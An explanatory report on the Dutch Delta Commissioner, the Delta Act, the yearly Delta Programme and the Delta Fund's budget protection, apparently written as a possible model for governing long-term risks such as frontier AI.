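# The Dutch Delta Commissioner and Delta Programme as a model for monitoring long-term risk, including frontier AI

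## Why the Netherlands created a commissioner for flood risk

The Delta Commissioner (in Dutch, *deltacommissaris*) is a Dutch government official who each year proposes the Delta Programme, the national plan for protecting the country against floods, securing its fresh water and adapting its land use to the climate. The office was created on 1 February 2010. Its legal basis since 1 January 2012 has been the Delta Act, which also covers the programme and a separate state budget fund, the Delta Fund. The commissioner, who does not build dikes or run a ministry, has to get many public bodies to plan and carry out work whose results may not matter for fifty years, and report on their progress every year.

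### Who lives behind the dikes, and who looks after them

About 55% of the Netherlands can flood. According to *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, 26% of the country lies below sea level and rivers can flood another 29%. PBL issued the correction because the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had used PBL text in 2007 that wrongly put the whole 55% below sea level.

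Much of the Dutch economy is in areas that would flood only rarely. *Size of the economy in flood-prone areas*, by the national statistics office CBS, combines flood maps with regional accounts. Places that flood about once in ten years produced 1% of gross domestic product in 2022. Places that would flood once in a thousand years produced 34%, and the widest zone, which would flood only in events expected once in 100,000 years or less often, produced 53%. Most of the exposed economy is behind large dikes and would flood only if they failed, so people can live there all their lives without seeing a flood. Output in the widest zone rose from about 340 billion euros in 2010 to 525 billion in 2022, although its share of the economy hardly changed.

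No single authority manages all this water. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management makes national policy, and its executive agency, Rijkswaterstaat, designs, builds and manages the national works. The provinces set regional water policy. Municipalities share responsibility for excess rainwater with the water boards and have a large say in where new houses go. The water boards are regional authorities that deal only with water. They maintain dikes, manage regional waters and levy their own taxes. Voters choose board members from party lists, including one from the Party for the Animals (Waterschap Drents Overijsselse Delta, 2023).

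*Working together with water* (2008), the Deltacommissie's advisory report that led to the present arrangement, put the yearly cost of managing and maintaining flood defences and water supply at roughly 1.2 billion euros. The water boards paid about 960 million of that, central government 150 million and the provinces 85 million. A minister who wanted to change the country's flood protection therefore depended on the water boards, which had their own voters and income.

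### The flood of 1953

On the night of 31 January to 1 February 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-west Netherlands. It opened 96 large breaches and nearly 400 small ones, flooded 200,000 hectares and drowned 1,836 people, according to *The history of the Delta Works* by the Watersnoodmuseum, a museum about the disaster. The museum's *About The Flood* reports that about 72,000 residents had to leave their homes for a long time.

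Johan van Veen, who headed research on tidal rivers and estuaries at Rijkswaterstaat, had warned since the late 1930s that the defences were too weak, but the war and then reconstruction took precedence. Two days before the flood, the Storm Flood Commission, with which he worked, published its final report, which included a plan for dams across the sea inlets between the islands of Voorne and Walcheren. In his conclusion, van Veen proposed continuing the studies as soon as possible.

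The government moved faster after the flood. It set up a Delta Committee on 18 February 1953, according to the Nationaal Archief's archive inventory *Delta Commissie*. Parliament passed a first Delta Act in 1958 to close the sea inlets between the Western Scheldt and the Rotterdam Waterway, and construction of the dams, sluices and storm surge barriers of the Delta Works continued until 1997. The committee also weighed the probability of a flood against its consequences to decide how strong a defence should be, and this work led to the safety standards of the 1960s.

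### Costs now, benefits later

Those standards were still in force half a century later, but in an audit of 1 January 2006, 24% of the flood defences did not meet them, and inspectors could not determine whether a further 32% did. The standards were also out of date, because the same dikes now protected far more people and property.

Building a dike costs money now, but it may not prevent a flood until 2070, and voters will never see the flood that didn't happen. Members of the House of Representatives serve for four years, often less. The Deltacommissie wrote in its chapter on decision-making that spending on flood protection pays off in the distant future and competes with spending whose benefits are visible soon. Decisions on water need a horizon of 50 to 100 years, while spatial planners often look only 10 to 25 years ahead. The public takes protection for granted and does not consider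 it urgent. Because so many authorities share the work, there is a risk that none of them accepts final responsibility.

It is less clear how much elections contributed to the neglect. The audit measured the condition of the dikes but did not examine its causes, and the committee itself cited a counterexample. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Dutch governments paid for two enormous projects, the North Sea Canal and the New Waterway, without a disaster to prompt them and despite large overruns, because they were convinced that the country would otherwise lose its trade to Hamburg and Antwerp. Elected politicians can therefore invest for the long term when the loss looks real and near, but flood risk rarely looks that way. The designers of the new arrangement had to deal with both short electoral terms and a lack of attention to the risk.

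### A committee without a disaster

In September 2007 the cabinet appointed a second Delta Committee, with nine members including its chairman, the former minister Cees Veerman. The committee was to advise on protecting the coast and the low-lying land behind it, looking as far ahead as 2100 to 2200. Veerman noted in his foreword that it was unusual for the cabinet to seek advice "not because a disaster has occurred, but rather to avoid it". The government later described the high river levels of 1993 and 1995 as a reminder, but the committee could not point to a recent disaster like the 1953 flood. It said the task was urgent even though the threat was not acute.

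The committee commissioned about twenty climate experts to work out how bad sea level rise could plausibly get. They estimated a rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and 2 to 4 metres by 2200, including the sinking of the land. The Dutch meteorological institute's 2006 scenarios gave 0.35 to 0.85 metres for 2100, excluding the sinking. The committee acknowledged that it had chosen upper limits and that any estimate beyond 2100 was weak. It argued for using upper limits so that future generations would not be left with defences that couldn't withstand the worse outcomes.

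That choice led to disputes over the scenarios. When the House debated the Delta Act in 2011, Anne-Wil Lucas of the liberal party VVD was pleased that the Delta Commissioner was working with less contested figures than Veerman's committee had used. But her support for the law did not depend on the figures, because she argued that sinking land and a rising sea were reason enough to prepare (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg*, 2011).

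### What the twelve recommendations proposed

The committee presented its report on 3 September 2008. Eleven of its twelve recommendations concern the country's land and water. The first was to raise protection levels tenfold in all diked areas, with new standards set around 2013 and all measures in place before 2050. Others covered sand for the coast, building in flood-prone areas, the capacity of the Rhine and the Meuse, and raising the IJsselmeer, the large freshwater lake in the north, by up to 1.5 metres.

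The twelfth recommendation covered organisation, money and law. The committee wanted a steering committee of ministers under the prime minister, a permanent committee in parliament, and a "Delta Director" to keep the work coherent and on schedule. The Minister of Transport, Public Works and Water Management would keep ultimate political responsibility. The Delta Director would turn national goals into regional tasks for the next 25 years and, where necessary, make decisions himself.

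The committee estimated that its programme would cost an extra 1.2 to 1.6 billion euros a year until 2050. It proposed a Delta Fund, separate from the rest of the budget, so that spending on dikes would not have to compete each year with the urgent demands of the moment. The Netherlands had already used such a fund to close off and partly drain the Zuiderzee, and the Zuiderzee Fund stayed outside normal budget policy until the work was complete. (The estimated cost of that project rose from 190 million guilders in 1891 to 380 million in 1925, and the final bill was about 3 billion.) The Delta Fund would draw on loans, which would spread the burden over the generations that benefit, and on part of the state's natural gas revenues. The committee admitted that gas revenues were riskier, since a reserve built from them might soon have to compete with everything else that the gas was paying for.

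A new Delta Act would secure all this in law. The cabinet endorsed the main points within the month and agreed that a legal basis would help successive governments keep to one course. It explained its choices in the bill's explanatory memorandum (Tweede Kamer [House of Representatives], *Memorie van toelichting*, 2010). The Delta Director became the Delta Commissioner, who would promote the programme under the minister's responsibility but not take decisions himself. The government dropped the rules on buying land and compensating owners because it thought existing law was sufficient. The fund would start with the existing water budgets and receive at least a billion euros a year from 2020, instead of relying on a mixture of loans and gas revenue.

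### From report to law

The House did not want to wait for the statute, so on 5 November 2009 it passed a motion from the members Koppejan and Boelhouwer asking the government to appoint a commissioner before the end of the year. The Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Besluit betreffende de instelling van de deltacommissaris* (2010), a decree that took effect on 1 February 2010, created the office a month after that deadline. According to the explanatory note, the commissioner's duties include communication because long-term water safety is not an acute task, so the public's sense of urgency can fade.

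Wim Kuijken, the first commissioner, began that day by laying a wreath at the national monument to the 1953 flood. In his afternoon speech, which is still on the Delta Programme's website, he announced that the bill was going to the House the same day.

The cabinet fell less than three weeks later, on 20 February, over the Dutch military mission in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, but stayed on as a caretaker until October. By then the office existed, with a small staff and its own budget, and its work continued. The caretaker cabinet sent the first Delta Programme to the House on 24 September 2010, together with its responses to the points Kuijken had raised. A new government under Mark Rutte took office on 14 October. House members then asked for the new government's position on the same points, according to the list of questions in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, and it answered on 16 November.

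When the bill reached the responsible House committee on 20 June 2011, its supporters were far apart politically. Esmé Wiegman of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, argued that short-term politics is bad for water safety. Lucas recalled that the engineer Cornelis Lely had drawn up his plan for closing off the Zuiderzee in 1891, but work on the great dam began only in 1927. She argued that such a project needs someone to drive it, and that the commissioner could be that person. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she also had reservations. She feared that the commissioner would get caught up in day-to-day politics, called the fund an easy target in a time of cuts, and thought that the commissioner should ultimately aim to make himself unnecessary.

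The House adopted the bill unanimously on 28 June 2011, according to the Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*. The Senate passed it on 29 November without debate or a vote, in a batch of fifteen bills that also covered gas supply and health insurance, according to the Eerste Kamer's official record for that day, *Hamerstukken* (2011). The Act came into force on 1 January 2012.

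The Delta Act is an ordinary statute that amended the Water Act, so a later parliament can change it by a simple majority. The Centre for Public Impact's otherwise useful case study, *The Delta Act*, wrongly places the Delta Programme in the Dutch constitution.

### The office and its surroundings

Three people have held the post. The Delta Programme website lists Kuijken as serving from 1 February 2010 to 1 January 2019, Peter Glas from then until 30 November 2023, and Co Verdaas from 1 December 2023. Glas, who had studied biology and law, left when he reached retirement age, according to the Delta Programme's *Peter Glas to resign as Delta Commissioner in December* (2023). Both Glas and Verdaas had chaired water boards, Glas for many years. Verdaas had also been a member of parliament and, briefly, a state secretary.

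Around the commissioner stand several other parts:

- The Delta Programme combines national framework decisions, a preferred strategy for each region and concrete plans of work, and the government presents it every September along with the budget.
- The Delta Fund pays for national flood protection and freshwater measures.
- Legal dike standards, in their present form since 2017, fix how small the probability of flooding must be, with stricter values where a flood would do more harm.
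- Adaptation pathways are sequences of measures in which the next one is taken before the current one stops being enough.
- A Signal Group of experts reports each year on outside changes that might affect the plans.
- Every six years the partners reassess the programme's main decisions and strategies.

People who study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, look for institutional models like this one because they also want governments to act before a disaster. In January 1953 the closure plans existed on paper two days before the flood, but they helped nobody that winter. A warning needs someone whose job is to pursue it and a response that the people in charge have agreed on beforehand.

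## The Delta Commissioner's powers and the yearly programme

Articles 3.6a to 3.6e of the Water Act deal with the Delta Commissioner, and articles 4.9 and 4.10 deal with the Delta Programme. All seven came from the Delta Act, whose official text is *Deltawet waterveiligheid en zoetwatervoorziening* (2011), published in the Staatsblad, the Dutch law gazette. The Delta Programme's unofficial English translation, *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011), is adequate for the outline, but it overstates the commissioner's powers in several places and is out of date on appointment and dismissal.

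### Appointment, term and dismissal

Under article 3.6a, the Netherlands has a government commissioner for the Delta Programme who works directly under the minister, currently the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management. The government appoints the commissioner by royal decree, which the King and a minister sign, and the council of ministers must agree. Parliament does not vote on the appointment. The term is at most seven years and can be renewed once.

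The term limit came from the House of Representatives. *Amendement van het lid Van Veldhoven* (Van Veldhoven, 2011) proposed it on 20 June 2011, the day of the committee debate, and the sentence went into the Act word for word. *Amendement van de leden Koppejan en Jacobi* (Koppejan and Jacobi, 2011), submitted the same day, was more radical. It would have made the office optional by saying that the government "can" appoint a commissioner, although Koppejan had signed the 2009 motion that asked for one. The final Act leaves out this change and states that there is a commissioner, so although the government can let a commissioner go, it has to go back to parliament to abolish the post.

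Seven years is longer than a parliamentary term, so a commissioner can stay on when the cabinet changes. But seven years is the maximum, and a government could appoint someone for two years. Wim Kuijken left seven years to the day after the Act came into force, and Peter Glas served for just under five years.

The original bill did not cover dismissal. The government added it later, partly because the Christian Democrats (CDA) had asked about it, according to the explanation in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. The 2011 text allowed suspension and dismissal by royal decree. The Dutch introduces this provision with *voorts* ("furthermore"), which the translation misrenders as "accordingly", making it seem that the council of ministers also had to agree to a dismissal.

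The legislature has since rewritten the article. In the newer wording, the government "designates" an official as commissioner, and the designation ends automatically once the role is no longer part of that official's work. The newer wording drops the sentence on suspension and dismissal but keeps the term limits and the need for the cabinet's agreement. Neither version lists the grounds on which a government may remove a commissioner, so the Act does little to stop a minister from replacing one if the rest of the cabinet agrees.

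### Proposing, asking and consulting

Under Article 3.6b, the commissioner makes a yearly proposal for the programme, promotes consultation with public bodies, companies and civil society organisations, and monitors, reports and advises on progress. By law he presents his proposal to two ministers, the one responsible for infrastructure and the one responsible for economic affairs and agriculture, each for the matters within his own field. The Dutch text calls them "Our Ministers", a term defined in Staatsblad (2014). The translation has "the council of ministers", which would mean the whole cabinet.

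The decree that created the office in 2010 listed more tasks. Under it, the commissioner could propose agenda items for a ministerial sub-council and propose that other authorities use their powers when the programme needed it. The Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat explained that he could also speak in parliament at the minister's request, but only about facts. The decree lapsed on the day the Act came into force, according to the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu van 2 december 2011* (2011), and the five articles do not repeat these tasks.

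Some of these powers remain in practice. According to the Delta Programme's description of the office, the commissioner may take part, as an expert, in the ministerial sub-council on infrastructure, which the prime minister chairs. He may advise ministers without being asked. If progress is at risk of stalling, he may suggest that they use their own powers.

The commissioner's right to information under article 3.6c is narrower in the Dutch text than in the English translation. In the translation, he can obtain from ministers "all information" necessary for the programme. In the Dutch text, he receives, on request, the data that others must by law supply to those ministers. On the wording, this would include a safety assessment that a water board has to send to the minister, but not a ministry's internal calculations or figures that a company had shared voluntarily. The articles also give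 him no right to demand information directly from a water board, a municipality or a company.

Article 3.6d requires the commissioner to consult provinces, water boards and municipalities regularly. The agenda must always include the programme's progress and proposals for new measures. The original bill named only provinces and water boards. The government added municipalities in the same amendment as the dismissal clause, which made sense because they have so much say over where houses are built. The duty falls on the commissioner alone, and the article does not require municipalities to attend or agree.

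Article 3.6e bars the commissioner from holding any other post in water management, nature, the environment or spatial quality, whether in public administration, the civil service or the private sector. (The translation leaves out the civil service.) In a 2010 government document on the bill, hosted on berthub.eu, the cabinet expected this ban and its other additions to make the commissioner more independent. Neither Glas nor his successor Co Verdaas could have kept chairing a water board while serving as commissioner.

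### How independent the commissioner is

Mark van Twist and three colleagues at the Netherlands School of Public Administration wrote a chronicle of how the office came about. The Delta Programme's *Netherlands School of Public Administration publishes chronicle about Delta Commissioner* quotes the chronicle's description of the post as "a free role removed from ministerial responsibility and political intervention". Read literally, this contradicts the English version of article 3.6a, which places the post "under the direct responsibility of the Minister".

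The chronicle is wrong about the law. The Dutch wording of the article sets the line of reporting, placing the commissioner directly under the minister. But Dutch ministers answer to parliament for the officials under them, so the minister is also responsible for the commissioner. The 2010 decree explicitly placed the commissioner's work under the minister's responsibility. According to the Delta Programme's own description, final political responsibility lies with the minister, not the commissioner.

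According to the explanatory note to the decree, the commissioner would stand beside the ministry's hierarchy and advise the minister independently of the "standing organisation", meaning the permanent departments. In an ordinary ministry, a water expert's warning passes through several layers of managers, who each have other priorities, but the commissioner can take it directly to the minister. The commissioner also got his own premises, a budget and a staff office of ten to fifteen full-time posts.

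The separation from the ministry was never complete. In December 2010 the ministry's secretary-general, its most senior official, delegated authority to act to the director of the commissioner's staff office (*Ondermandaatbesluit directeur stafbureau deltacommissaris*, Staatscourant, 2010). Since the Act came into force, the Delta Fund, which the minister manages, has paid for the office.

The chronicle is more convincing as history. Since the Second World War, the Netherlands has had only a handful of government commissioners with policy tasks, and the Delta Act was the first law to give one a permanent basis. When the cabinet fell in 2010, parliament declared the bill "controversial", which in Dutch practice means leaving it for the next government. It still passed unanimously after the elections. Van Twist and his colleagues concluded that everyone wanted the office, or at least that no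 one opposed it.

That account somewhat understates the doubts in parliament. In November 2010 the social-liberal party D66 welcomed the bill but had questions and worries about the commissioner's exact role, according to the Tweede Kamer. The right-wing PVV thought the bill was mainly symbolic. Eight days before the vote, two members were still trying to make the office optional. The ministry commissioned the chronicle, although this does not make its account wrong.

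So the commissioner can fairly be called independent of the ministry's departments, but not of the minister. However, because of the rules on the yearly programme, he can put unwelcome advice in writing and have it reach parliament.

### What the programme must contain

Under article 4.9 the programme must contain the measures of national importance to prevent or limit floods and water shortages, and measures for water quality where these belong to the same tasks. It may also contain "ambitions" in other fields, such as nature or recreation, as long as they do not detract from the main tasks. The liberal VVD and the CDA had asked for a clear distinction between the main tasks and these ambitions. In the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2011), the government's written answers to the parties, the responsible minister agreed that the distinction was necessary to spend the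 money well.

The same article sets the programme's time horizon. For the next six years, the programme must show, in as much detail as reasonably possible, which measures the authorities will carry out and what money they will have, with maintenance separate from construction. For the twelve years after that, it only has to indicate measures or kinds of measures and the money that will presumably be available if policy does not change. The translation omits "presumably" (*vermoedelijk* in Dutch) and reads "shall be available", so a water board planning a dike for year ten could mistake a forecast of funding for a promise.

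Counting from 2026, the programme gives detailed plans through 2031 and outline plans through 2043. Both periods move forward a year each September. When a dike project moves from the outline into the six detailed years, someone has to give it a date and a budget. The project can still be postponed, but that is harder to do unnoticed because readers can compare the programme with the previous year's.

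The national water plan covers a longer period and must contain a vision for at least forty years. The Delta Act also added this requirement, but the translation omits it. The PVV asked whether it would be better to think in decades than to look a hundred years ahead. The government replied in February 2011 that water infrastructure has a long life, so decisions about it must allow for different futures. It wanted to make large investments only when necessary but have them ready in time, and to adjust its plans each year through the programme.

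The VVD had the opposite worry, that the daily work of current projects would crowd out long-term planning. The government responded by putting both in one programme but organising them separately. Current dike and river projects would keep their own managers, money and organisation. The commissioner would oversee the connection between these projects and the long-term plans, and could advise on it without being asked.

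### One year, from draft to budget day

The preparation of the Delta Programme 2026 shows how this works. According to the 2010 decree's explanatory note, the commissioner plans the yearly revision, follows the current projects, collects possible new ones and makes sure that everyone's contributions arrive on time. He then turns them into a single proposal, including what it will cost. The later steps have dates, most of them from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL* (2025), a memo in which officials asked their minister to approve the cabinet's draft reply:

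- **17 June 2025:** A draft of the programme goes to the CFL, a committee of officials from several ministries.
- **29 July:** Verdaas sends the programme to the minister, Robert Tieman, with a covering letter that contains his advice.
- **19 August:** The CFL discusses a draft of the cabinet's reply, on which the ministry has consulted eight other ministries.
- **21 August:** Officials ask Tieman to approve the draft reply within five days.
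- **2 September:** The programme and the reply are on the agenda of the RFL, the sub-council of ministers for the physical environment.
- **16 September:** On budget day, Tieman sends both houses of parliament the programme, the commissioner's letter and the cabinet's reply.

The last date follows from article 4.10, which requires the minister to present the programme at the same time as the Delta Fund's budget for the coming year (Eerste Kamer, *Waterwet*, 2017). Members of parliament can therefore compare the plan with the budget. The House filed the cabinet's reply with the papers on the fund's 2026 budget (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2025).

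Parliament debates the programme after budget day, and the minister must then tell both houses in writing what conclusions he draws from the debate for carrying out the programme. Those conclusions count as part of the programme, so parliament can change it, but only through the minister.

Officials from the ministries see the draft six weeks before the commissioner formally submits it. This gives them time to correct errors and settle disputes, but also a chance to talk him out of something before the public has read it. The early review helps explain how Tieman could write in September that the programme had broad support from everyone involved. Two years earlier, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2023) had opened its letter on the Delta Programme 2024 with almost the same sentences. That letter also mentioned the commissioner's "sense of urgency", and added that he had expressed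 it the year before. Now that the phrase has become standard in these covering letters, it may sound less urgent to the people who read them.

### What happened to the advice

Article 4.9 gives the commissioner's advice some weight by requiring the programme to indicate how it takes account of his proposal and advice. The ministry treats this as an obligation on the cabinet. In the August 2025 memo, officials reminded Tieman that the cabinet had to state how it would use the advice, and that sending the reply to parliament with the programme and the budget would meet that duty.

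The cabinet does not have to follow the advice, and the article does not require it to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation or to set a date for acting on one it accepts. But it cannot quietly ignore the advice, because the letter and the reply appear together in the published programme.

In the *Nationaal Deltaprogramma 2026*, Delta Commissioner Verdaas advised the minister to start a joint study of how to get a timely picture of the work's long-term financing and control it, how authorities and sectors could reach the best solutions together, and which coalitions in society could contribute. The cabinet accepted this advice and promised to start the study with the Delta Programme's steering group and to propose a design for it soon.

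The commissioner had less success with an older recommendation, made by June 2024, that the Delta Fund should grow along with the expected costs of climate change. The water boards' national association, the Unie van Waterschappen, asked for the minister's view of this in a paper for a parliamentary debate, *Inbreng commissiedebat Water 25 juni 2024* (2024). In its September 2025 reply to parliament, the cabinet also expected the work to increase, with financial consequences, and the pressure on the fund to rise, but it did not promise to let the fund grow.

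The cabinet wanted a study first so that it could set out the cost of replacing and renovating old waterworks alongside the cost of adapting to climate change, and find out how much of the work was feasible. It also wanted to consider water in relation to housing, the energy transition and farming. These are sensible questions, and an open-ended increase in funding would have been hard to defend without answers to them. Still, the cabinet accepted the advice to study the financing and left the advice to increase it for later.

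### Influence without orders

The commissioner cannot spend money from the Delta Fund, order a water board to raise a dike, or order a municipality to keep houses out of a low polder. He has no veto over a budget, a building plan or a cabinet decision, and he cannot penalise an authority that falls behind. The Water Act as it then stood let provinces and the minister give water boards binding instructions, but the government chose not to give the commissioner the powers of decision that the Deltacommissie had proposed for its Delta Director.

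There is a good case for limiting the commissioner's powers in this way. Water boards answer to their own voters and would have reason to keep their distance from a commissioner who could overrule them. He depends on them for much of what he knows, since he has no right to demand it. They can tell him early that a project is in trouble because he cannot penalise them for it. Ministers did not have to give up any authority to him, which probably made it easier for parties as far apart as the VVD and the ChristenUnie to vote for the office. A commissioner who ran budgets would have had to defend them in parliament, or have the minister do so every week, and would soon have become the political figure that Anne-Wil Lucas feared.

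Verdaas seems to see the job this way. In his 2025 letter he pointed out that, as commissioner, he could draw up the assignment and the plan of approach for the study himself. He preferred to start jointly with the minister, the ministry and the steering group, because the work affects many parties and depends on their partnership. He could have written a plan faster alone, but the finance officials and water boards who have to pay would have found it easier to ignore.

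It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the design of the office. The statements about broad support come from ministers and from the programme itself. Many in the water sector praised both the office and the way Kuijken did the job, which suggests that some of his authority was personal and would not pass automatically to a successor. The post of Delta Director was never created, so nobody can compare it with the Commissioner's.

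The commissioner's weak powers are most clearly a drawback when cooperation between regions can't settle a question. In the same letter Verdaas wrote that some choices would have to be made nationally and might need to come first, partly to keep regions from waiting for each other. His example is the distribution of scarce fresh water, since what one region gets limits what another can plan. If every region would rather wait, meetings will not settle this and someone has to decide, but the commissioner can only point out that the decision hasn't been made.

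Money also limits the Commissioner's influence. A cabinet can agree to a study at little cost, but a larger fund requires higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Because the Commissioner has no formal power, one would expect ministers to accept his proposals on process and decline those that require more spending. The two pieces of advice fit this expectation but are too few to establish a pattern.

The advice can still have an effect when other people use it. The water boards' question in 2024 carried more weight because they could cite a government commissioner instead of just asking for money for themselves. Members of parliament can do the same each autumn, when they have both the commissioner's letter and the fund's budget, but they will not if parliament is busy with other things.

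Verdaas has kept asking for funding. The Deltacommissaris' *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), published on 15 September 2026 after the latest six-yearly review, puts more investment in water management first on its list of what the country has to do. It also calls on all the authorities to work on structural funding for adapting land use to the climate.

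## The Delta Fund and how far its money is protected

The Deltacommissie hoped that a separate Delta Fund would keep dike funding out of the yearly competition for money, while Anne-Wil Lucas feared that the fund would be an easy target for cuts. The 2025 and 2026 budgets gave some support to both views.

### A budget within the budget

The Delta Fund is a budget fund (in Dutch, *begrotingsfonds*), a separate budget within the national budget with its own income, spending and legal purpose. It is ring-fenced, meaning the minister may by law spend its money only on that purpose. But the money for later years has not been set aside. The amounts shown for 2035 are estimates, and the state will still have to provide the money that year.

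The Delta Act's articles on the fund, as translated by the Delta Programme, list four sources of income: the infrastructure ministry's budget, other national budgets, third parties, and other income connected with the fund's goals. The articles set no minimum for any of these. The minister manages the fund and may use it to build, improve, maintain and operate the waterworks that central government runs, and to give subsidies.

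The fund also pays for collecting, processing and distributing data, for studies, and for the commissioner's office. The law therefore gives monitoring a source of money. The original 2026 budget allocated 38.1 million euros to studies of flood protection and 2.3 million to studies of fresh water, together about 2% of the fund. The researchers still depend on a budget that the minister manages, but cutting their work would free very little money for dikes.

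Parliament has already widened the fund's purpose once. Under the 2011 text, the fund could pay for water quality only as part of work on floods and fresh water. An amendment by the MP Jacobi removed that condition from 1 January 2015, according to the fund's annual report for 2025 in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. Since then, the money used for dikes has also been available for improving water quality and restoring nature, even where this does nothing to prevent a flood.

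The rules on when the money can be spent matter as much as the rules on what it can be spent on. The then minister, Robert Tieman, explained two differences from an ordinary budget in a letter to the House of Representatives, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief technische werking investeringsfondsen naar aanleiding van het WGO Begrotingsonderzoek 2026 IenW* (2026). The ministry can plan and make commitments fourteen years ahead, compared with four in an ordinary budget. As a rule, all money left unspent in one year also remains available in later years, whereas an ordinary budget can carry over at most 1% of its total.

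Large projects need unspent money to carry over because they run late for reasons outside the ministry's control. A dike may have to wait for a permit, a piece of land or a contractor. In an ordinary budget, a delayed project could lose its money, but in the Delta Fund the money remains available. Under the Delta Act a deficit also carries over, so overspending in one year reduces what is available in the next.

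The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions. The Mobility Fund, which pays for national transport infrastructure, works in the same way, but Tieman reported that the government had taken 150 million euros out of the fund's surplus from 2024. A cabinet with a majority can take money from either fund in this way.

### What the fund holds

The Staatsblad's *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat* (2026) set the fund's spending for 2026 at 1,924 million euros:

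| Budget line | Million euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in flood protection | 613.5 | 32% |
| Investment in fresh water | 58.4 | 3% |
| Investment in water quality | 253.6 | 13% |
| Operation, maintenance and renewal | 486.9 | 25% |
| Network-related and other costs | 421.4 | 22% |
| Experiments under the Delta Act | 90.2 | 5% |
| **Total** | **1,924.1** | |

The three investment lines total about 926 million, nearly twice the maintenance line. The line for network-related and other costs is harder to classify because it includes the "investment room", a reserve that the ministry has not yet assigned to projects.

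The same act put expected receipts at 167 million, almost all of it the water boards' share of the cost of a joint dike programme. That left nearly 1.76 billion to come from the national budget, so the fund depends heavily on what the cabinet proposes and parliament approves each year.

Each new budget extends the fund's estimates by one year. The Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2025* put spending at €1,723 million for 2025 and at an average of €1,887 million a year up to 2038. The 2026 budget runs to 2039. A water board planning a dike can therefore always see about fourteen years of estimated funding. But the Delta Programme covers eighteen years, and the 2026 budget does not cover the last four, 2040 to 2043.

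Actual spending rose from 1.1 billion in 2020 to 1.9 billion in 2025, according to Tieman's provisional figure for that year. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise. The increase is still evidence that cabinets have not been quietly underfunding the fund. For years the ministry struggled to build projects fast enough to use the money. In January 2026 Tieman wrote that money was no longer going unspent, and that there was now capacity to do necessary maintenance that the budget could not cover.

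The commissioner has a regular opportunity to comment on this. In the Delta Programme 2026, for example, a chapter on the fund compares the available budgets with the expected cost of the work and assesses whether the programme's finances are secure. In a budget debate in February 2026, one member of parliament argued that the fund already had too little money to carry out the programme up to 2039, and that the six-yearly review would increase the cost (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

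The cost of a single structure can substantially change these figures. Replacing the pumping station and sluices at IJmuiden, where the North Sea Canal meets the sea, may cost 1.4 to 2.3 billion euros, according to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). That equals about nine to fourteen months of the fund's entire budget.

### How a cabinet can take money without breaking the rules

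Parliament adopts and amends each part of the national budget, including the Delta Fund, by a separate law. The fund's fourteen-year figures help planners but do not bind the next parliament. A cabinet could halve the ministry's contribution without changing the Delta Act, but it would have to propose the cut openly and win the vote.

Withholding compensation for inflation attracts less attention. The ministry plans projects in today's prices, and the government normally adds money to the budgets each year to keep up with rising prices. If it adds less, each project's budget stays the same on paper but covers less work.

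The cabinet can reduce what the Delta Fund can buy with a single spring decision, without cancelling any dikes. If prices rise by 3% and the government compensates for only half of this, a yearly budget of €1.9 billion is short by about €28 million. If the government never makes up the difference, the budget is short by at least that much every year, or roughly €400 million over fourteen years.

In the 2025 spring budget, the government withheld part of that year's price compensation, the money that keeps funds level with rising prices. The Mobility Fund alone lost 2.1 billion euros up to 2039, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. Some of the withheld money paid for reversing cuts to education. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked whether this was a one-off, the government answered that it was structural, according to the chamber's papers on the Delta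 Fund. A minister may not spend the Delta Fund on schools, but a cabinet may spend the fund's price compensation on them because that money has not yet entered the fund.

The next cabinet, under Rob Jetten, again withheld part of the fund's price compensation, this time the 2026 compensation from 2028 onwards. In its spring budget for the fund, the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds (J) voor het jaar 2026* (2026), the compensation falls from 50.3 million euros in 2027 to 29.3 million in 2028. The same document applied the cabinet's general savings on the civil service to the fund. These begin at 1.8 million in 2027, reach 22.8 million a year from 2030, and total about 245 million by 2039. The fund's legal purpose did not exempt it from these savings, which had nothing to do with water, though they are small relative to the fund's total and a leaner organisation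 may be a good idea.

The ministry can also move payments from one year to another, but the House has to agree explicitly to every shift. Tieman rightly stressed that this differs from a cut, because the project keeps its full budget.

Still, the shifts of 2025 and 2026 show how hard the fund can be to follow. Since 2014 the ministry has planned more work for the early years than it has cash for, because it assumes that some projects will be late and others can take their place. Plans and money still balance over the whole term. In 2025 the ministry increased the excess of planned work over cash as a trial. That spring it also moved 650 million euros in the two funds to later years because it did not expect to need the money yet, and in the autumn it brought 290 million of this forward again.

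The Delta Fund ended 2025 with a deficit of 159.6 million because more work went ahead than that year's cash allowed. By law, the deficit was charged to 2026. Planned work for 2026 then exceeded the available cash by 491 million, so the ministry brought 225 million forward from 2027, which reduced the gap to 266 million. According to the spring budget, the causes included the withheld price compensation, earlier shifts and setbacks on projects.

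Members of parliament need a table that traces each budget line from one version to the next. Without it, they can't tell whether money has been shifted or cut, and their consent would mean much less. The ministry had announced that the 2026 budget would be the last to include this table for the Delta Fund. After the House objected, the ministry agreed with the finance ministry to keep the table in a form that covers whole budget lines.

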